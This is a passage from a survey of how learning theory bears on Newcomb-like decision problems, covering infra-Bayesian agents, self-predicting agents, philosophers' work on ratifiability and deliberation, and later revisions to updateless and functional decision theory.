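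Kosoy had explained in 2019 how a learner could find the better policy by considering two partial hypotheses. According to the first, termites come with a probability of 1% whatever the learner does, so refusing to pay guarantees an average loss of no more than $10,000. According to the second, termites never come if the learner pays. This hypothesis fits everything the learner will ever see, but it leaves open whether a letter will arrive. In the worst case, the house has termites and there is no letter to answer, so the learner can't guarantee a loss below $1,000,000. The learner acts on the hypothesis with the better guarantee, so it refuses to pay.

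*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* extends the method to more problems. It replaces the infinite reward with a rule that disregards a sequence of events once the agent has contradicted the prediction. One of the new problems is counterfactual mugging, in which a predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she gives you $10,000 if she predicted that you would pay on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. In 2019 Kosoy had doubted that her learners could handle this case, because no observation seems to reveal that the predictor responds to what you would have done. The newer model includes such a predictor among the agent's hypotheses, and under that hypothesis the best policy is to pay.

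A boundedly rational inductive agent does the opposite in both of the new problems, if each request for money counts as one decision problem. When the letter has arrived, paying always costs $1,000 and refusing always costs $1,000,000. When the coin has landed heads, refusing costs nothing. Theorem 3 then settles what it does:

| Problem | Boundedly rational inductive agent | Infra-Bayesian agent |
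|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with acts foreseen | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| XOR blackmail | Pays | Refuses |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuses | Pays |

Basing decision theory on learning therefore doesn't settle which decision theory is right. The two agents differ because one learns from the result of each choice and the other evaluates a whole policy, including what happens when no letter arrives. Philosophers and AI-safety theorists were arguing about whether to evaluate choices or policies before anyone brought learning into the debate.

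Infra-Bayesian agents also fail in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which an updateless agent gets right. If the predictor is infallible, Murphy can pick the case in which the predictor expected you to take both boxes on seeing them full, and so left B empty. You then never see B full, so you can't prove the prediction wrong, whatever you had planned to do. Every policy has an empty box as its worst case, so the agent sees no advantage in a policy of leaving the $1,000. The trouble disappears in the long run if the predictor sometimes fills B by mistake. With an error rate of 1%, the agent has a less than 1% chance of going 500 rounds without seeing B full. The post proves that infra-Bayesian agents approach the best policy whenever a problem satisfies a condition it calls "pseudocausality". Roughly, any worse policy must differ from the best one in at least one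 situation that can arise under the worse policy.

Caution can also worsen an agent's results. Aryal and colleagues compared an infra-Bayesian agent with ordinary Bayesian ones in a game where the better of two slot machines might be a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. When 99% of the games had a trap but a Bayesian agent had put the chance at 1%, its median shortfall against the best policy was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% of the games had a trap and the Bayesian agent knew this, its median shortfall was 0.4, compared with 39.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

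### Agents that predict their own actions

All these theories need someone to supply a suitable set of hypotheses. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent would do if it began with every computable hypothesis about a world that includes the agent itself. One of them, Marcus Hutter, devised AIXI, a widely used mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI predicts what it will observe after each possible action, but treats the action as coming from outside the world it predicts. The agents in the 2025 paper also predict their own actions.

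If an agent has a single set of beliefs about itself and everything else, its actions can be evidence about what others will do, and this has a large effect on how it chooses. In a prisoner's dilemma between two identical prisoners, one who treats her choice as independent of her twin's will confess. An agent that predicts itself notices that its twin runs the same program and expects the twin to do whatever it does. It compares one year in prison if both stay silent with five if both confess, and stays silent. Meulemans and his co-authors recognise this as EDT. They argue that the reasoning is rational for an agent that is part of the world it models, and not just a useful habit.

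Meulemans and his co-authors also argue that nobody needs to build in the belief that similar agents act alike. Their agents give more weight to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A world with two similar agents has a shorter description than a world with two unrelated ones, because one description can serve for both agents. The researchers prove that an agent that weights hypotheses this way always starts out expecting some connection between its own policy and its surroundings.

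It is harder to show that the agents can learn to predict each other. A Bayesian learner's predictions become accurate if it gives the truth some probability from the start, a condition known as having a "grain of truth". With two learners this condition becomes circular, because each agent's hypotheses must include the other's policy, which depends on the other's hypotheses. Adding the missing policy to one agent's hypotheses changes how that agent behaves, which makes the other's hypotheses incomplete. Meulemans and his co-authors avoid this circularity by constructing a predictor that can make consistent predictions about worlds containing agents who use the same predictor.

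Meulemans and colleagues prove that, given a grain of truth, the agents approach what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is very nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are connected to everyone else's. The agents' predictions become accurate for what actually happens, but an agent can still be wrong about actions it never tries, just as a value-based learner can once it stops exploring. Further conditions are needed to show that the agents approach an equilibrium in which their beliefs about similarity are also correct.

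### What prompted each theory

The three theories make learning part of the definition of rational choice, so learning theory has clearly influenced this branch of decision theory. It is a separate question whether anyone developed them in response to experiments on learners in Newcomb-like problems, or to the 2021 theorem. The dates and citations suggest that hardly anyone did:

| Work | Year | What its authors set out to solve | Role of the 2021 theorem |
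|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesianism | 2020 | The world is too complex for any of the agent's hypotheses | None, since the theory came first |
| Bounded inductive rationality | 2023 | Agents cannot compute everything, and environments can refer to the agent | Absent from the reference list |
| Embedded universal predictive intelligence | 2025 | Learners have to deal with other learners | Absent from the introduction |
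| Aryal and colleagues' program | 2026 | Nobody had turned infra-Bayesianism into a working learner | Cited as motivation |

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of Kosoy's earlier posts about "incomplete models", which she was already applying to repeated Newcomb problems in the 2019 discussion. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a later introduction, traces the theory to her research programme on learning theory and AI alignment. The post on transparent boxes and blackmail takes its problems from papers by decision theorists and cites no experiments with learners.

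"A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality" is a less clear-cut case. It credits a different inspiration, a 2017 method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Its adversarial offer is a simpler version of a problem that Oesterheld and Conitzer had published in 2021 as an argument against CDT. But Oesterheld also co-wrote the paper on value-based learners, and the acknowledgements thank people at a 2021 workshop, so he was probably working on both at about the same time. He may have learned from the value-based learners paper without citing it. The missing citation shows only that he and his co-authors did not use its theorem as a premise or as a reason for their theory.

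Aryal and colleagues do use it as a reason to evaluate policies directly, and they take some of their test problems from the same paper. But their agent updates its beliefs and chooses a policy by rules from the theory of 2020, which they leave unchanged.

The 2025 theory drew partly on experiments in which several learners with partly conflicting interests train together. Meulemans and his co-authors start from the poor results of ordinary reinforcement learning in this setting, citing work that goes back to 1996. The other learners in those studies adapt to what an agent has done, but unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, they don't read its policy in advance.

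## Whether philosophers of ratifiability and deliberation took up the results

The 2021 theorem is about ratifiability, so philosophers who work on that notion had the most reason to respond to it. Yet two later papers that cite it are in reinforcement learning, and neither takes a position on whether rational choices must be ratifiable. Four works of decision theory written since 2021 do not cite it. Three of these changed the debate about deliberation, but in response to other philosophers' arguments, not to learning programs.

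### Environments that simulate the learner

Aryal and colleagues cite Bell and colleagues three times in their 2026 paper to motivate the design of their agent. They do not consider in any of these passages whether a rational agent must choose a ratifiable act.

Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Pseudo-visibility*, apply the idea to computer games. In their example, a player drinks a potion and the guards must then pretend not to see him. During training, the game runs the guard's program on the same scene with the player removed, and deducts a penalty if the guard's real action is different. The guard learns to ignore the player until he gets so close to the treasure that losing it would reduce the guard's reward by more than the penalty. Alexander and Pedersen cite Bell and colleagues for environments that look up the agent's policy. The guard's training fits the definition of an NDP,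 because the reward depends on what the policy prescribes for a scene the guard is not in. They don't use the theorem, but they do suspect that ordinary learners would fail to work out the penalty, so they label each scene with the action the guard would take if the player were gone.

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) also developed a broader version of the idea in *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning*. Their environments can run a copy of the agent through any history, including one that the agent will never have, whereas an NDP can look up only the current policy. They released 25 of these environments. In one, the agent wanders through rooms, a quarter of which have a button. In a room with a button, the agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing it and −1 for leaving it alone. In a room without one, the agent's action makes no difference. The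 reward depends on what the agent would do if there were a button, and is −1 if it would push and 1 if it would not.

Four standard learning programs each spent 100,000 steps in these rooms, in five repeated runs. The table compares their results with three fixed policies:

| Agent | Average reward per turn |
|---|---|
| Never pushes | 0.50 |
| Tosses a coin at every button | 0 |
| PPO | −0.24 |
| Q-learning | −0.45 |
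| DQN | −0.47 |
| A2C | −0.50 |
| Always pushes | −0.50 |

All four programs did worse than a coin toss. Theorem 2 explains why Q-learning and DQN, which are value-based, could not learn to leave the button alone. In a room with a button, pushing always earns a reward 2 higher than not pushing, whatever the environment predicts, so only a policy of always pushing is ratifiable. The theorem doesn't cover PPO and A2C, which adjust their policies directly, but they also failed to learn to leave the button alone.

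In a later version of the paper, Alexander and colleagues define a general score that adds up an agent's rewards across all suitable environments of this kind, giving more weight to simpler ones. Two agents that behave identically in every situation they reach can still get different scores, because an environment may reward one of them for what it would do in a situation that never arises. The score measures how well a program takes its own behaviour into account. It is not a theory of rational choice, and they do not present it as one.

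### Huttegger's route from EDT to two boxes

Philosophers were meanwhile working on an older question, whether an EDT agent who deliberates carefully enough will agree with a CDT agent. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells argued that she will. Suppose your little finger tickles whenever the million is in the box. Once you have noticed whether it tickles, your choice gives you no more evidence about the box, so even an EDT agent should take both boxes. Eells thought that a self-aware agent's knowledge of her own beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a "metatickle", always works the same way. Whatever the predictor detected in her can affect her choice only through those beliefs and desires, so once she knows them, her choice is no further evidence.

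Skyrms objected in 1982 that she may never get that far. For an EDT agent, everything depends on a gap between two probabilities: the chance that the box is full if she takes one box, minus the chance that it is full if she takes both. In dollars:

lead of one-boxing = 1,000,000 × gap − 1,000

One-boxing looks better as long as the gap is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of either act. For example, the gap might be 3.2 × p × (1 − p), where p is her probability of taking both boxes. If she starts undecided, the gap is 0.8, as it would be with a 90% predictor, and she leans towards one box. The gap shrinks as she becomes surer that she will take one box, and reaches 0.001 when she is about 99.97% sure. The two acts then look equally good, and she stops leaning further. Skyrms described her as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

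Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, asks why a rational agent would stop there. Her choice would still be evidence about the box, so more thought might still teach her something. He therefore lets the gap shrink as deliberation goes on, whichever way she is leaning at the time. Suppose that it halves at every step:

| Step | Gap | Lead of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
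| 0 | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| 5 | 0.025 | $24,000 |
| 9 | 0.0016 | $563 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | −$219 |

For nine steps she leans more and more towards one box. Then two-boxing takes the lead, and since the gap keeps shrinking, its advantage approaches the full $1,000. She turns round and becomes certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger argues that the outcome doesn't depend on the exact speed, as long as the gap keeps closing and she always leans towards the act that currently looks better. (Under some rules, an agent who starts out completely certain of one-boxing never moves.)

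Eells had tried a different repair, in which the agent feels an urgency to decide and so avoids getting stuck. Huttegger objects that the choice then depends on something other than the agent's beliefs and preferences, such as whether she tends to procrastinate. The result would be a new decision theory and not a defence of EDT.

Huttegger accepts that the gap may not close. If you believe that the predictor knows more about how you decide than you could find out by reflecting, your choice remains evidence about what is in the box even after you have learned all you can about your beliefs and desires, and you might end up taking one box. He says that such an agent doesn't regard herself as acting with "integrity", because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule influences her choice. David Lewis had objected to Eells that a theory of choice should also advise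 agents who lack full self-knowledge. Huttegger replies that he wants to compare the best versions of the two theories, and that whether real people can follow them is a separate question. Two-boxing also doesn't require the gap to close completely, since it takes the lead once the gap falls below 0.001.

Bell and colleagues' work would have given Huttegger a mechanical example of both outcomes. The learner's policy serves as the metatickle, and the learner takes both boxes when the predictor reads only the policy, but one box when the predictor also foresees the act. Huttegger's argument doesn't need this example, though, because it concerns an agent who reasons about her own beliefs. He had to show that such an agent would keep thinking after her options looked equally good, and he could not have shown that with a program that averages rewards.

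### Khan's test on Death in Damascus

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, tried Huttegger's method on a problem in which neither act is stable. Her traveller, Tereza, can stay in Damascus or pay 1 to flee to Aleppo:

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

If Death is 99% reliable, an EDT agent who doesn't deliberate values staying at 0.1 and fleeing at −0.9, so she stays. A CDT agent who deliberates ends up undecided between the cities. For the two theories to agree, Huttegger's process would have to leave the EDT agent undecided at the same point, which Khan puts at a 47.4% chance of fleeing. With these payoffs and this reliability, the two acts actually have equal value at about 44.9%, but Khan's argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

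Let s be the chance that Death is in Aleppo if Tereza stays, and f the chance that he is there if she flees. Staying is then worth 10s and fleeing is worth 9 − 10f, so:

lead of fleeing = 9 − 10 × (s + f)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent's preference depends on the difference between two such chances, and deliberation removes that difference, whereas Tereza's preference depends on their sum. If deliberation moves s and f towards each other by equal amounts, the sum never changes, and neither does her preference. She starts with s = 0.01 and f = 0.99, so staying is better by 1 throughout. She becomes certain that she will stay, although by then she gives Death an even chance of being in either city.

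If the sum is exactly 0.9, the two acts look equally good throughout deliberation. Khan calls the set of all such beliefs the "plane of indifference". Deliberation doesn't change the initial leaning of an agent who starts on this plane. An agent who starts below it flees. For example, if Death is 99% reliable about people who stay but only 80% reliable about people who flee, the sum is 0.81 and fleeing is better by 0.9 throughout.

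Everything here depends on how s and f come together, which Huttegger had left open. Starting again from 0.01 and 0.99, there are several possibilities:

| How the two chances come to agree | Final chance that Death is in Aleppo | Staying | Fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| They meet halfway | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| f falls to 1% | 1% | 0.1 | 8.9 |
| s rises to 99% | 99% | 9.9 | −0.9 |

Khan thinks meeting halfway is the most plausible route, since both chances reflect Death's reliability and Tereza has no reason to trust one more than the other. Other routes can cross the plane of indifference, but Tereza's deliberation would have to follow a particular route at a particular speed to leave her torn at the right point. Khan considers an agreement reached this way forced.

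Khan also proves that a plane of indifference exists in a wide range of problems with two acts and two states, and shows how to find it from the payoffs. A theorist can therefore tell in advance whether the details of deliberation will matter. Khan had not yet investigated larger problems.

Khan challenges Huttegger's thesis that EDT and CDT conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective, as when hidden factors influence her choice. Khan gives Tereza complete self-knowledge and has deliberation remove all correlation between her act and Death's location, yet the two theories still disagree.

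When Death reads the policy, Bell and colleagues' learners meet Huttegger's requirement, because the learner's action gives no further information about where Death is. But Death's location still depends on how likely the learner is to flee. With Khan's payoffs, a fully exploring learner that converged would flee with probability 45%, since the two cities look equally good at that point. In Khan's version of Huttegger's process, Tereza's beliefs about Death stop responding to her leanings once s and f agree, so nothing pulls her back from certainty. Keeping her beliefs responsive to her leanings might repair the process, though it would add an assumption about what the agent knows. Neither Khan nor Huttegger compares the process with these learners.

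### Fusco's move towards ratifiability

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco defends ratifiability for reasons unrelated to learning programs. Fusco is responding to a proof that Adam Elga published in 2022, following earlier work by Arif Ahmed. Elga asks you to consider two bets, given that you are confident a certain deterministic theory describes the laws of nature.

- In the first bet, you win by raising your hand if the theory is true, or by keeping it down if the theory is false. You should apparently raise it.
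- In the second, you get a million if the distant past was such that, according to the theory, you would now raise your hand. You also get a thousand for keeping it down. This is a Newcomb problem, so CDT tells you to keep it down.

Elga proved that no single set of probabilities can justify both answers, given some assumptions about what you may suppose. Fusco accepts the proof but denies that you have to use the same probabilities in both cases, because the prizes on offer can change what you expect to do, and therefore what you think a predictor expected. You may start with the same beliefs in both bets and still act on different beliefs in each.

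She illustrates this with someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A reliable predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected the person to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected them to go. Out of habit, the person starts 75% sure of staying. Staying is then worth $7.50 and going $3.75, so under Skyrms's rules the person becomes surer of staying and ends up with $10. In a Newcomb version, the predictor instead put $20 in the person's bank account if she expected them to stay, and anyone who goes to Secaucus gets another $5. Going is now better by $5 whatever the prediction was, so the same person, with the same initial beliefs, goes.

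Fusco then departs from Skyrms. In the first problem, anyone who became sure of going to Secaucus would expect to find $15 there and nothing in Hoboken. But Skyrms's agent never becomes sure of it, because Secaucus looks worse than Hoboken until the probability of going there passes 40%. Fusco would let the agent pass through the stage where Secaucus looks worse, and requires only that no other act look better once the agent is nearly certain of one. This condition, causal ratifiability, allows either town.

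Fusco does give up part of a theory that she otherwise follows, but a proof about determinism prompted the revision. The New Jersey problem has the same structure as Bell and colleagues' Coordination Game, in which a learner could settle on either of two choices even though one had twice the payoff. Fusco has a reason not to rely on that result to support her complaint that small improvements can trap an agent. She notes that many of Skyrms's rules come from evolutionary game theory, where populations do change by small local steps, and says that her objections to such steps don't apply there. A learning program that adjusts its estimates gradually resembles those populations more than it resembles a person who can see the whole problem at once.

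### Sjölander's test of whole theories

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, comes closer to judging theories by results. He complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without saying how they measure performance. He measures it from the viewpoint of a policy-maker who could teach everyone the same decision theory and wants people to do as well as possible on average.

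In Newcomb's problem, whether people do better with CDT or EDT depends on how much teaching them CDT instead of EDT raises the chance that the predictor expects them to take both boxes. They do better with CDT if the increase is less than 0.001 (the $1,000 divided by the $1,000,000), and with EDT if it is more. Sjölander assumes here that the agents have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is good enough for EDT agents to take one box.

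In an appendix, Sjölander considers a theory that tells people to take both boxes with probability p, while the predictor expects two-boxing with a probability that depends on p. He notes that the best value of p may lie between 0 and 1. Bell and colleagues had studied essentially this kind of predictor, with a learner who plays repeated rounds. Sjölander asks which policy is best, but not whether anyone could learn it, and he leaves repeated decisions to future research. An experiment with learners could bear more directly on his project than on Huttegger's, because a policy-maker needs to know what people will do after being taught a theory.

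### What reference lists can miss

The reference lists of Huttegger, Khan, Fusco and Sjölander do not include Bell and colleagues' paper, but the literature is large, and other philosophers may well have cited it. Fusco and Sjölander do cite work connected to AI safety. Both cite *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), which presents FDT in *The Journal of Philosophy*, and Sjölander also cites a 2023 paper by Matt MacDermott and two co-authors that describes decision theories with causal graphs. Bell and colleagues published at a machine learning conference, which may explain their paper's absence from the four lists better than its subject does.

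Publication delays could explain Huttegger's omission. Khan's reply to him, which cites his article as forthcoming, came out in July 2023, three months before the article itself. The newest item in Huttegger's reference list is dated 2022, but Fusco lists the same item under 2020. He could therefore have written most of his paper before the theorem appeared. This explanation doesn't work for Sjölander, whose paper dates from June 2026.

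Philosophers may also have heard about the learning results in conversation. Huttegger thanks Fusco and Skyrms for "formative discussions" and lists Khan and Joyce among those who commented on his paper, and Fusco thanks Huttegger. If one of them had mentioned the results to the others, their reference lists might not show it. Oesterheld co-wrote the 2021 paper, and his earlier analysis of agents that seek an overseer's approval appeared in *Synthese*, a philosophy journal. Philosophers who know his work could have come across the idea in that article or in discussion with him.

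Two groups may also reach similar ideas separately. The first version of Alexander and colleagues' paper is dated 13 October 2021, so it is almost exactly as old as Bell and colleagues' paper. Sjölander's appendix may be another example. A reader who assumes that every similar idea was borrowed may overestimate a result's influence.

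## Whether functional and updateless decision theory changed

The AI-safety theorists had much closer ties to the learning research than the philosophers did. Oesterheld and Joar Skalse, two of the four people who wrote the 2021 paper, also write about decision theory, and Oesterheld has worked with Abram Demski, who proposed several changes to UDT. UDT changed after 2017, and some of its supporters came to doubt parts of it. Many of their criticisms also apply to FDT, because an FDT agent that chooses whole policies is updateless. But they argued from thought experiments and proofs, not from the behaviour of learning programs.

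### Deciding before you know enough

A card game in Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates what UDT does well. Alice gets a High or a Low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob, who is good at working out how Alice reasons, then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every Low card, she loses nothing when her card is Low. But Bob can then infer that any hidden card is High, so she loses $1 when it is High and 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. If Alice follows UDT, she therefore hides even a Low card, although showing it would save her 25 cents in that round. Demski and Garrabrant add that UDT only makes sense if the agent's earlier self can foresee every possible situation.

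Updateless decision theory requires agents to choose before they update, but no realistic agent can foresee everything, and thinking changes an agent's beliefs much as observation does. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposed a compromise in which the agent thinks briefly, chooses a policy, and follows it while it goes on thinking. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019), he objected that such an agent may commit to a bad policy, because the best available theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements guarantees almost nothing about the agent's early beliefs.

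The 2019 post also describes a problem that arises when UDT agents meet. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A UDT agent can commit to driving straight, and an opponent who works this out will swerve. If both drivers are UDT agents, each wants to commit first, and the earlier a driver commits, the less she knows about the other. Demski called this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". He had come to think that UDT was "wrong in spirit rather than only in detail", though he still thought agents should be updateless about ordinary observations.

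Most accounts of how players reach an equilibrium have them learn by playing the game many times, in reality or in their imaginations, as in fictitious play. But repetition also creates a great many equilibria, some very bad for everyone, a result called the folk theorem. Demski suggested that agents might have to learn to be updateless instead of relying on a fixed set of initial beliefs. He presented this as an intuition, not a proof, and drew it from game theory two years before the ratifiability theorem appeared.

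### Wei Dai's doubts

Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, listed seven open problems for it in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). He was no longer sure that the theory was "even on the right track". One problem is that UDT assumes an agent can read its own source code, which humans can't do. Another is that people seem to care about themselves more than about their exact copies, but UDT doesn't allow for that preference. Nobody has settled how an agent should reason about what would happen if its program gave a different output from the one it actually gives.

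Another problem on Dai's list is a prisoner's dilemma played in a mixed population. Suppose two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. The population is 90% UDT agents and 10% CDT agents, and nobody can tell which is which. If the UDT agents cooperate, they average 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, more than the 1 they would get if they all defected. The CDT agents defect and average 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. A CDT agent in this population has no obvious reason to become a UDT agent, which made Dai wonder in what sense UDT was an advance.

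Kosoy replied that her research on learning had made UDT look more plausible. She described infra-Bayesian agents that start by demanding the best payoff in a game and gradually lower their demands until some group of them can secure what it demands. In her account, a CDT agent choosing a new decision rule is a slow learner choosing a faster one, and it could pick a version of her agents that would do no worse in Dai's problem. While writing the reply, she found and corrected mistakes in some of her earlier claims. Dai thought the approach was too new to change his mind much. Both treated learning theory as relevant to whether UDT is right, but they discussed mathematical results, some still unproved, rather than experiments.

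### Letting an updateless agent change its mind

Another group of revisions began with counterfactual mugging, in which the predictor asks for $100 when a coin lands heads, in return for a reward she would have paid on tails. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), also by Demski, has her return a week later with the same request about the same toss. A UDT agent pays again because it still judges the offer by its original beliefs, which gave heads and tails equal chances. If she comes every week for a year, the agent will pay $5,200 in total, despite knowing at every payment that the coin landed heads.

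Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author had proposed a remedy in 2023, called *Open-Minded Updatelessness*. According to LessWrong's page on it, it lets an agent change some of its probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. In a comment on Demski's 2024 post, one of the three explained that they had two kinds of change in mind. The agent might become aware of a possibility it had never considered, or it might reach a better view of how to choose its initial beliefs.

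Demski turned the idea into a formula in *Geometric UDT* (2025). He divides the agent's initial beliefs into hypotheses and treats them as parties to a bargain. Each hypothesis's fallback is what it would get if the agent updated on the evidence. The agent picks the policy that maximises the product of the gains over these fallbacks. In counterfactual mugging, if "heads" and "tails" are separate parties, heads loses $100 and gets nothing back, so there is no bargain and the agent refuses to pay. If a single hypothesis covers both outcomes of a fair coin, it gains on average from a policy of paying, so the agent pays. The answer therefore depends on how the theorist divides up the hypotheses, which the formula does not specify.

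In a later post, *Coherent Care*, Demski defended UDT against friends who still preferred CDT or EDT. He argued that a decision problem is a fair test only if an agent's beliefs match what happens when that agent faces it. The smoking lesion fails this test for a CDT agent who knows that she follows CDT. She will smoke whether or not she has the lesion, so she can't believe that the statistics linking smoking to the lesion apply to her. Demski also conceded a drawback of UDT. A CDT or EDT agent can choose using her present beliefs, but a UDT agent also needs initial beliefs from which to judge every policy, and someone has to say where they come from. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* recommends much the same choices, but as a way of cooperating with one's past self.

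*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) examines when an agent that can change itself would choose to keep its present way of deciding. It sketches proofs for several versions of UDT. Earlier work studied agents that must prove their actions will achieve a goal, but a theorem of logic limits how far such agents can trust their own proofs. Agents that reason with probabilities avoid that obstacle.

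### A bad case for every theory

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) questioned supporters of FDT's frequent practice of judging a decision theory by how well its followers do. In its example, you may take only one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. Someone prepared the opaque box after working out what some decision theory, say FDT, recommends in this very problem. She left the box empty if FDT permits taking it, and otherwise put in $2,000. You know all this.

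| What FDT permits | What its followers get | What someone else could get |
|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 for certain |

Whatever FDT recommends, a person with a different rule can do at least as well, and an FDT agent who picks the wrong one of the boxes FDT permits does worse. One can build the same trap for CDT, EDT or any improved version of FDT. The boxes hold the same amounts whoever chooses, so the usual reply of two-boxers to richer one-boxers, that the one-boxers had better options, fails here. Building the trap requires knowing what the theory recommends, but not predicting the agent.

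Skalse discusses three replies. The first is to call the problem unfair, but it's hard to find a principle that excludes it. The second is to say that FDT agents and others face different problems, since each knows her own theory and so has different beliefs about her own choice. Skalse thinks this may work, but an EDT agent and a CDT agent who can both predict themselves would then face different problems in Newcomb's case too, so nobody could compare their winnings there. The third is to insist that FDT is right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would otherwise get nothing. Skalse suspects that this also amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

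A value-based learner would do well on this problem. The contents depend on FDT's recommendation and not on the learner, so the learner could try both boxes and settle on the one that paid more. This isn't evidence that the learner has a better theory of choice, because the problem singles out FDT. If the person filling the box consulted the learner's program instead, the problem would become the Simplified Adversarial Offer with payoffs in dollars. Skalse's paper dates from January 2021, about nine months before the learning paper he co-wrote. One of its five references is Richard Bellman's 1957 paper on Markov decision processes, which Skalse uses only to say when two agents are in physically identical situations.

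| Change or criticism | Year | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a policy after a little thought | 2017 | Argument about agents with limited time to think |
| UDT agents cannot coordinate with each other | 2019 | Game theory and imagined games |
| No theory's followers do best in every problem | 2021 | Proof from a constructed problem |
| Seven open problems for UDT | 2023 | Thought experiments and conceptual puzzles |
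| UDT agents may revise their initial beliefs | 2023–2025 | Repeated counterfactual mugging and bargaining theory |
| Conditions under which UDT agents would keep their theory | 2025 | Proofs |

### Reaching the updateless policy through CDT

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) come closest to the subject of the learning experiments. They start from the idea that you might be the predictor's simulation of you, which led Neal to recommend one-boxing against a nearly perfect predictor. They ask whether CDT can always justify the policy that looks best in advance if the agent has suitable beliefs about which copy it is.

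With a less accurate predictor, it matters what those beliefs are. Suppose she tosses a coin. On heads she fills the opaque box at random, and on tails she simulates you and fills it if the simulation takes one box. This makes her right 75% of the time. On one view, called "thirding", you assign a probability of 1/3 to each of three possibilities: being the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, or the simulation after tails. On another, called "halfing", heads keeps its probability of 1/2 and the two tails possibilities split the rest equally, so the probability that you are the simulation is 1/4.

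Both views favour one-boxing if the transparent box holds $1,000. But suppose it holds $400,000. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $650,000. A CDT agent who might be the simulation compares the million that her choice could put into the box with the $400,000 she would give up if she is real:

- Thirding: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000 = $66,667 in favour of one box
- Halfing: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, so she takes both

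Only thirding leads her to the better policy here. Economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, with such beliefs, CDT can justify the best policy whenever everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of it. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and twins that resemble the agent less closely.

They call the parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy "dependants". A decision problem then works as follows:

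1. The agent chooses a policy.
2. A "dependence function" turns that policy into a policy for each dependant. For an exact copy, the two policies are the same. The 75% predictor fills the box with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing.
3. The problem moves through a series of states. In each state one dependant acts, choosing at random according to its own policy.
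4. When the problem ends, the agent receives a payoff.

The agent's real choice in front of the boxes counts as the act of one of the dependants. The agent considers how likely it is that it is each dependant, and how much its act would change what that dependant does. Several combinations of these beliefs work, but the less likely the agent thinks it is that it is the predictor, the more it must think its act would influence her if it were.

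Their main result is that, with such beliefs, a policy is ratifiable under CDT exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the average payoff calculated in advance. The best policy is therefore always ratifiable. The proof requires each dependant's behaviour to change smoothly with the agent's policy.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing always looks better to the learner by 5. Cooper and colleagues' agent reaches the opposite verdict because it gives itself an even chance of being the prediction. Taking one box instead of two gains 10 (the value of a full opaque box) if the agent is the prediction and loses 5 if it is real, for an average gain of 2.5. One-boxing is therefore the only ratifiable policy.

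A CDT agent might still choose badly, because bad policies can be ratifiable too. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma with her twin Theodora, who decides twice and forgets the first occasion. Theodora counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. On each occasion she behaves as if she had run three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority, with a 1 in 6 chance of doing the opposite. Dorothea's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 88%. Never cooperating is also ratifiable, and so is cooperating with a probability of about 36%, which gives her the lowest average payoff of any policy.

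The approach also fails in some problems where a dependant's behaviour can jump suddenly as the agent's policy changes, because no reasonable beliefs would let CDT justify the best policy. Cooper and colleagues count beliefs as reasonable only if the agent gives some probability to being each exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being any copy that can't exist.

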